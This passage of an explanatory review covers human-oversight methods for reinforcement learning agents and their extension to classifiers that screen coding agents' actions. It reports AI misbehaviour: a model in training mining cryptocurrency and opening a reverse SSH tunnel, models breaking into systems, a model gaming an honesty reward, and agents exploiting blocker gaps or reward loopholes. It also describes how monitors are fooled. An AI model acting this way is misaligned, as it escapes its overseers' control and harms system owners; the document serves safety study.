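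The researchers compared this blocker with one trained on data from a purely model-free agent, as in HIRL. The task was Island Navigation, a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the blocker stops, and precision is the share of its blocks that are justified.

| Labelled steps | Accuracy, hybrid | Accuracy, model-free | Precision, hybrid | Precision, model-free | Recall, hybrid | Recall, model-free |
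|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 57% | 69.4% | 53% | 100% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 55% | 80% | 52% | 92% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 78% | 81% | 70% | 100% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% | 100% | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Prakash and colleagues report a higher average recall for the hybrid, but their figures average 98.0 percent for the hybrid and 98.5 percent for the model-free version. The hybrid did raise fewer false alarms, which is useful because it allows a stricter cut-off. The three measures together imply that about half the test examples were dangerous, and that after 1,000 labels the model-free blocker stopped roughly 39 percent of safe actions and the hybrid 21 percent.

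The researchers think the hybrid's labels were better because its early behaviour was more varied. Under their schedule, the person labels only the first 25 episodes, when the agent is still acting at random, so the planner may have contributed little to the improvement. If so, a HIRL team could get much of the same benefit by letting its agent act at random for longer while the person watches.

The planner did help with safety later in training. The table gives the number of catastrophes in each of two grid worlds over 1,200 episodes. Policy gradient is a model-free method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them.

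| Agent | 4×4 GridWorld | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 162 | 188 |
| Policy gradient with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid with blocker | 7 | 22 |

In both worlds, the hybrid without a blocker had fewer catastrophes than the ordinary agent with a blocker. In Island Navigation, adding a blocker to the ordinary agent prevented only a sixth of its catastrophes, although the blocker had caught 96 percent of the dangerous actions in its test. As in Road Runner, the agent's behaviour may have changed as it learned, leading it into situations the blocker had not been trained on.

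The researchers used blockers trained on only 1,000 steps because a perfect blocker would have left nothing to compare. The tasks are also tiny. GridWorld has 16 squares and four moves, so a person working at the speed of the Pong overseer could label every combination of square and move in under a minute. These results give little idea of how many labels the hybrid would save on a game like Road Runner.

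### Judging behaviour that never happened

HIRL's overseer has to wait for the agent to attempt something dangerous, and the wait gets longer as the agent improves. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, removed the wait with a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). It works as follows:

1. **Learn a simulator.** Networks learn from recorded behaviour which starting states are plausible and how the environment responds to actions.
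2. **Invent behaviour.** An optimiser adjusts imagined states and actions until they form a clip that is worth asking about.
3. **Label it.** The user marks each step of the clip as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of networks learns to predict the labels.
4. **Repeat, then deploy.** When the user is satisfied with what the networks have learned, the agent plans its actions using the simulator and the predicted labels.

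The optimiser makes a separate clip for each of four kinds of behaviour: behaviour on which the networks disagree, behaviour they rate highly, behaviour they rate badly, and behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. The highly rated clips expose mistakes in the networks' ratings that the agent would otherwise exploit. The badly rated clips, a quarter of the total, are meant to provide unsafe examples however careful the real agent has become.

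An optimiser left to itself may produce scenes that no person can interpret. ReQueST therefore chooses the clip $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how well the clip meets its goal, $p$ is the simulator's estimate of how likely such a clip is, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A high $\lambda$ keeps the clips realistic but makes surprising ones rarer. In a car racing game, the method worked best when the clips had to follow the simulator's predictions exactly. In a simple navigation task, it worked only when they were free to depart from them.

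In that navigation task, the agent started in a corner near the goal during training and in the opposite corner, next to a trap, during testing. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods in which the user labelled the agent's real behaviour never showed the user the trap, and their agents failed in 75 percent of tests. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to be hard for those methods, and a program with the correct labels stood in for the user. They also trained the simulator on random behaviour, which could be dangerous outside a game, although one simulator can be reused for many later tasks.

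#### Real people in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to avoid the edge, and their 15,000 runs trained the simulator. One contractor then spent ten hours watching simulated clips and sketching a curve with the mouse to rate how good each moment was. At the reported rate of about 90 seconds per sketch, however, all 700 would have taken 17.5 hours. Either way, about nine-tenths of the labour went into the simulator.

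Even in the best case, a standard model-free agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them contractors' mistakes. When the researchers removed the runs with these mistakes and retrained everything, the final agent was about as safe, so the simulator could be trained without recorded accidents. The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

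In another version, the distance between two blocks in the arena determined a standard agent's reward. The agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and barely learned to collect apples. The ReQueST agent learned its reward from human sketches, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

ReQueST took 170 hours of human work, far more than HIRL took per game and more than a person would have needed to supervise all of the Space Invaders training. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but ReQueST clearly still needed a lot of labour. The work was easier to organise, because many people could share it and labellers could take as long as they needed on each clip. Some of it was probably unnecessary, because the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches.

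People must still be able to do the work safely, and Rahtz and colleagues note that few could explore the limits of a helicopter without crashing it. They also point out that some tasks may have no nearly unsafe states to learn from. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, for example, is safe until it opens its gripper. For such cases they suggest recording what happens to plastic cups and hoping that the simulator generalises. The labeller must still recognise danger in a clip, so dangers that a human overseer would fail to recognise remain a problem.

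### Playing inside the simulator and giving reasons

ReQueST also makes its user wait while the computer generates clips. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reports that each 50-step clip of a car racing game took over three minutes to generate on the computer used. In the paper's own method, DROPJ, a person instead drives the car inside the learned simulator, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each supplied all the clips. The person then compares pairs of short clips. The table shows the human time each method needed for its best result.

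| | ReQueST | DROPJ |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 1.66 seconds | 7.88 seconds |
| Answers needed | 3,675 | 500 |
| Time spent answering | 102 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Time spent producing clips | 242 minutes of waiting | 5 minutes of driving |
| Total | 344 minutes | 71 minutes |

DROPJ also asks for reasons. The person says whether each clip is safe, and chooses between them only if both are. The method assumes that people prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with a probability that depends on the clips' total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$:

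$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

When both clips are safe, training pushes this probability towards 0.75 for the preferred clip, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. When only one clip is safe, the target is 1, which no finite gap can reach, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Staying on the road therefore comes to affect the learned reward more than driving fast does.

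In ten test drives, the DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone, and it slowed down for bends. But it scored significantly lower than one of the two preference-only versions.

Saunders and colleagues hoped that reasons would help a blocker learn what the danger is. DROPJ does not test that, because a reason only changes how much weight an answer gets and does not mark the grass in the picture. The method seems to have learned the colours of the scene. It still worked when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both.

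The researchers report no unsafe events during training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. But they first played the real game 600 times to train the simulator, and sometimes drove badly on purpose. At 30 seconds per game, that would add five hours to the 71 minutes. In practice a team might use existing driving records, or collect unsafe examples in controlled conditions, for example by letting a slow vehicle touch foam barriers.

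DROPJ is also sensitive to errors about danger. It still performed well when 60 percent of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong. When the errors concerned pairs with an unsafe clip, its performance held up somewhat at error rates up to 10 percent but collapsed above 15 percent. People rarely miss a car on the grass, but their error rate could easily exceed 15 percent with dangers as subtle as the silent programming defects.

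### Asking only in unfamiliar places

The person can also stay with the real agent and answer mainly when its surroundings are new. In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), a grid-world agent counts the number of times $f$ it has already asked about its immediate surroundings, and asks again with probability $p^f$. With $p = 0.5$, it always asks the first time, asks half the time after one question, and a quarter of the time after two. It offers two possible actions, and the person can choose one, accept either or reject both. If the person rejects both, the agent draws again.

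The agent trains its policy directly on these answers, so it does not then test the rejected actions itself. It also records clips of its behaviour for the person to compare later. The clips start at one step and get longer during training, because a person may see the value of an unusual move only after seeing its consequences. In a plant-watering task, this let the agent do better than its teacher's routine.

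Frye and Feige compared four ways of learning to cross an island without falling into the water, with 1,000 trials of each.

| Method | Average deaths in training | Questions before acting | Clip comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Clip comparisons only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Both, $p = 0.5$ | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Both, $p = 0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

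Eighteen more answers from the person prevented about 14 deaths, which is worthwhile. But at $p = 0.99$, the agent still asks 90 percent of the time after ten questions about the same surroundings, so the near-zero death rate in this small task came from nearly constant oversight. The "person" was a program that always gave the best answer, so the experiment shows that the method can work with perfect advice, but not how often a tired or mistaken adviser would let the agent drown.

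#### When does asking less stay safe?

An agent that asks less must infer something about the cases it doesn't ask about. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. A mentor who knows the right action can show the agent.

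Plaut and colleagues' earlier guarantee covered only the avoidance of catastrophes, but the new one also covers performance. The agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with the mentor when both start from the same state. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so their averages per step shrink towards zero. The agent starts with no knowledge, nobody resets it after a mistake, and the mentor does not have to be perfect.

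Like the earlier guarantee, the new one assumes that the mentor's behaviour is learnable and that advice carries over to similar situations. The second assumption, called local generalisation, has an exact form. In the earlier paper's notation, let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action in situation $x$ and $\mu(x,a)$ the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there. Then, for some constant $L$,

$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

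Suppose $L$ is 0.001 per metre, and the mentor has shown the agent how hard to brake 30 metres from a crossing. If the agent brakes equally hard at 28 metres, the added risk is at most 0.2 percentage points. The agent therefore does not need to ask about situations close to ones the mentor has already shown it. The assumption is much less useful for the porcelain cup, because a slightly looser grip may make the agent drop it.

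The guarantee also takes effect slowly when a situation has many features. With $n$ features, the bound on total regret over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on average regret per step takes $2^{2n+2}$ times as many steps, which is 16 times as many for one feature and about four million times as many for ten. This is a worst-case bound, and a practical system might do far better, but the designers of a car with a camera can't use the theorem to predict when the car will no longer need a safety driver.

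### Doing nothing when nobody is available

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the mentor and gives the agent a safe way to do nothing. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and for each new input it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives at most 1 and can lose any amount. The inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and similar inputs have similar rewards. An input's distance from a fully familiar one measures how unfamiliar it is.

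Their algorithm abstains from every input beyond a distance of $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that distance is about 14. Within it, the algorithm divides the inputs into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there does harm, then abstains in that cell permanently. If the reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single mistake loses about 14 at worst, so the agent can still learn from mistakes while the harm from each one is limited. For any fixed distribution of inputs, its average regret per input, now measured against the best possible choices, shrinks towards zero.

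No algorithm can guarantee this if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 inputs, all at distance 1,000. Acting might gain 1 point every time or lose 999 every time, and the agent can find out which only by acting. It may miss out on 1,000 points if it never acts, and it may lose 999 if it acts even once. Either way, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should abstain every time.

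Abstention could replace a human watching the agent in tasks that can wait. A system that sorts medical scans could leave the strange ones for a doctor, who would review only those. Abstention can't protect Xu and colleagues' puck, which keeps sliding if the agent does nothing. The abstention model also assumes that the agent's choices don't affect which inputs come next, but the Road Runner agent's own learning took it into the corner where its blocker failed.

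### A mentor who need not recognise every danger

HIRL's overseer has to recognise a catastrophic action to veto it. The method in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) needs only a mentor who knows a safe way to act. For example, a mentor who always crosses a river by the main road avoids a rotten footbridge without having to know that it is rotten. An agent that stays close to what its mentors have done benefits from this habit without anyone labelling the footbridge as dangerous.

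The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. Long experience of good rewards makes it confident in familiar situations. In a new situation it can't rule out the terrible reward, so its estimate of future reward drops. When the estimate falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If the agent thinks there is a probability $q$ that it will get $-L$ from now on, its estimate is at most

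$$1 - (L+1)\,q,$$

so the mentor takes over at the latest when $q$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 999$, a one-in-500 suspicion is enough.

The safety theorem covers any event that a computer program can recognise. If the shortest such program is $K$ bits long and $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$, where $C$ is a fixed constant, the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause the event. A human player would probably never wait in the top corner of Road Runner to be killed, so with a large enough $L$ the agent would not have found that trick.

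Protecting against more complicated events requires a larger $L$, and every ten extra bits in an event's description multiply $L$ by 1,024. The theoretical limit on how often caution makes the agent call a mentor grows in proportion to $L$, so broader protection may also take more of the mentors' time.

The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. They acknowledge that the agent would also avoid harmless novelty, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. The protection fails if a mentor causes the harmful event first. The agent might also build a successor that lacks its caution, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

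The mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. At step $t$ this happens with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the mentor keeps control for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. The share of time under a mentor eventually falls to zero, which makes it possible to prove that the agent comes to perform about as well as its best mentor. But it falls slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the HIRL experiments, a mentor would be in control about 70 percent of the time around step one million and 40 percent around step 100 million. A designer could schedule fewer takeovers, but the proved learning rate would no longer apply. Ebtekar and Cohen also allow a trusted AI policy to act as mentor, which would reduce the human labour if someone could first establish that the policy is safe.

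## How has the idea been applied to language models?

Companies that build language models now use classifiers to check what the models write and do, much as HIRL's blocker checked an Atari agent. Most of these classifiers run after training, while people use the model, and the newest ones follow written rules instead of learning from human vetoes. They stop far more of the dangerous commands than distracted users do, but they still miss up to 17 percent in their developers' own tests.

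### Injuries in stories

Saunders and colleagues named Microsoft's Tay chatbot as a case for live human monitoring, but nobody can read every message that a popular chatbot sends. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety group Redwood Research tested how close a classifier could come to catching every catastrophe. They had a language model read three sentences of a story and write the next one, and they counted a sentence that described an injury to a character as a catastrophe. A second model scored each sentence, and if the score was above a cut-off, the generator wrote another. Like the Road Runner agent, the generator had to try again after a veto, but unlike that agent, it did not learn from its rejections.

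The classifier first trained on about 166,000 snippets of fan fiction that contractors had labelled. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it on the results:

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored below 0.05.
2. A larger language model, GPT-3, paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still missed.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score.

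This is the red teaming that the HIRL researchers had proposed for their blocker.

| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a miss, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a miss, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

After training on the attacks, the classifier took contractors about twice as long to fool, but they could still do it in under an hour. The misses they found also became milder. Among ten sampled for the first classifier, the worst involved a character who had lost a hand, while the worst for the final one only implied that somebody's father had died. However, the researchers used the tool themselves with different tactics and found more direct injuries than the contractors had, so the doubling may not hold for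 other attackers.

The classifier's miss rate on ordinary text was already about 0.08 percent before any attacks, because the researchers could set the cut-off very low, at about 0.002. At that cut-off, the classifier rejected a quarter of harmless snippets, but this did little damage because the generator could always write another sentence. Human raters found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones. A car approaching a pedestrian, however, can't keep proposing actions until the classifier accepts one.

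To measure such a low rate, contractors labelled 100,033 snippets at least twice each and found 2,447 injuries. The classifier missed two of them, so the true rate could be as high as 0.26 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the test could not show whether the attacks had helped. Even at the measured rate, a system that checked 100 million such snippets would let through about 2,000 injuries. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure highly reliable classifiers, and they use the time needed to find a miss as a second measure.

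### From approval prompts to automatic approval

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf, so it can delete a database or publish a password by mistake. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file, which gave the user the same role as the human overseer in HIRL.

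Users approved 93 percent of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and users did reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them. By August, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

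OpenAI saw the same habits among its own employees. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". That permits almost anything, because a Python program can run any other command.

Anthropic also tested people's vigilance by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It allowed only six of the commands that the testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

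Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the testers had little to lose because they were working in an environment built for the study. People guarding their own files might do better. But refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which fits the decline in attention among people who supervise reliable automation.

This is a problem for training a blocker on ordinary users' vetoes, as HIRL would, because a classifier that copied these testers perfectly would let through 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands.

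### How the replacement decides

Claude Code's auto mode sends risky commands to a second language model, which is given more than twenty written rules about what to block. The rules include bans on irreversible deletion, sending internal data to outsiders, disabling security logs and skipping review on shared systems. The model first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the command, it reasons at length about whether the user authorised it.

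The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files it has read. Anthropic's engineers removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving something. They removed the file contents because an attacker could hide instructions in them.

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network. Only commands that need to leave it go to a reviewer, a separate Codex agent with its own written policy. In one illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The original agent found a safer way in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

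### How often the classifiers are wrong

The developers' own tests give these error rates:

| System and test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 0.4% |
| Codex, synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 9.7% |
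| Codex, synthetic attacks through planted instructions | Missed | 0.7% |
| Codex, actions by OpenAI staff that needed approval | Refused | 0.9% |

The 17 percent figure is the most informative but also the least precise, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9 and 30 percent. Human vetoes serve here as test data: the cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

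Anthropic examined the actions the classifier had wrongly allowed and found that it had usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier would treat the request as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

The quick first stage on its own would have missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 actions, but it would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. The second stage removes most of those false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. HIRL's cut-off controls the same trade-off, but Anthropic accepted more missed actions in exchange for fewer false alarms, which HIRL's goal of zero catastrophes would rule out.

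An outside test produced much worse figures. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios built from routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling a job, with requests that ranged from vague to specific. Of the 142 actions the testers judged risky, 115 went ahead, a miss rate of 81 percent. This is partly because Claude Code lets some kinds of action through without consulting the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70 percent among the actions the classifier checked. Another language model did most of the judging, with human checks, and deciding whether a vague request covers a deletion is partly a matter of opinion. Even so, the gap between 17 and 81 percent suggests that no single figure describes the classifier's reliability.

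Red teaming helped, as it had with the story filter. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks, some of which Anthropic never had access to, fell from 12 to 7 percent.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Auto mode is now the default for most users, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

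### Compared with HIRL

| | HIRL | Story filter | Claude Code and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the classifier's standard | The overseer's vetoes | Contractors' labels | Written rules |
| When it blocks | During training and afterwards | In use | In use |
| What follows a block | A penalty and a substitute action | Another attempt | A written reason and another attempt |

With written rules, developers don't have to wait for an agent to attempt something dangerous, and they can change the rules in an afternoon. But somebody has to think of each danger beforehand, which is the problem that vetoes were supposed to solve. A language model interprets rules more flexibly than the hand-written checks that Saunders and colleagues rejected. Some fixed checks remain, though. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that no mode approves automatically, including recognised attempts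 to delete critical folders.

*Hedwig* (2026) stays closer to HIRL. It trains a small classifier on the user's approvals and denials, and the classifier influences how often a coding agent checks in before changing files. The researchers tested it with two simulated users, one cautious and one who approved 19 of 20 requests. The system inferred that the second user preferred fewer check-ins and relaxed its checks on low-risk plans. This is convenient if the user judged each request carefully, but risky if they approved requests without much thought. *Hedwig* limits this risk by keeping some safeguards, such as those for security-sensitive files, regardless of what the user seems to prefer.

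Neither coding classifier penalises the agent. The agent receives a refusal as text and can take account of it for the rest of the session, but its network doesn't change. It starts the next session with the same tendencies, so the classifier has to stay in place permanently, as HIRL's blocker does. An advantage is that the agent isn't trained on its blocks, so it has no training pressure to seek out the classifier's gaps, whereas the Road Runner agent did.

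The agent can still find a gap by chance if it keeps retrying, so both companies limit how many times it can be refused. Claude Code asks the user to step in after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex reviewer, Codex stops after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry, though the reviewer may refuse it again.

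Much of what a coding agent does can be undone, unlike the actions of a car. Claude Code allows edits to a project's files without consulting the classifier, since version control keeps the earlier copies. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) goes much further with a system called Caper, which saves a snapshot of a sandbox before running each command in it. An approver then examines what the command did, and if it blocks the command, the system restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason. This should help with commands whose effects are hard to predict from their text, which is where a HIRL overseer is weakest. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a leaked password, so anything that leaves the sandbox still needs a check before execution.

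### Harmful actions during training

HIRL was designed to prevent harm while an agent is still learning. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes such harm during the training of ROME, a language model that learned by reinforcement learning to complete software tasks with real tools. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the training, flagged attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but then matched the firewall's timestamps to the training records and found that the agent itself had launched the commands behind the alerts.

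The agent had diverted some of the training hardware to mining cryptocurrency and opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer get past the firewall. Neither action was part of any task it had been given. The violations recurred intermittently over several training runs.

The firewall alerted the team, but the tunnel was already in use. A HIRL-style blocker would have had to recognise the command before it ran. The team instead set out to change the agent. They built tasks containing hidden temptations, such as modifying a protected system file to finish sooner, and paired them with examples of safe solutions for later training.

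Anthropic's best-documented incidents of 2026 happened during security tests of trained models, when Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other cases as severe. The scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed harm that stayed inside the training systems. Anthropic also replayed three of the incidents and found that auto mode's classifier would have blocked two.

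After the incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already halted some of its reinforcement learning. Anthropic used the pause to build a classifier for those environments, similar to one it had made for security tests. The earlier classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

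Anthropic applied HIRL's arrangement to the training of large language models, but modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the blocker. HIRL's penalty creates that incentive whenever the blocker has gaps, as happened in Road Runner.

Developers can also undo some of what training has taught. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments responsible. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults, including rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Automated monitors had flagged faulty environments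 before then, but human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms.
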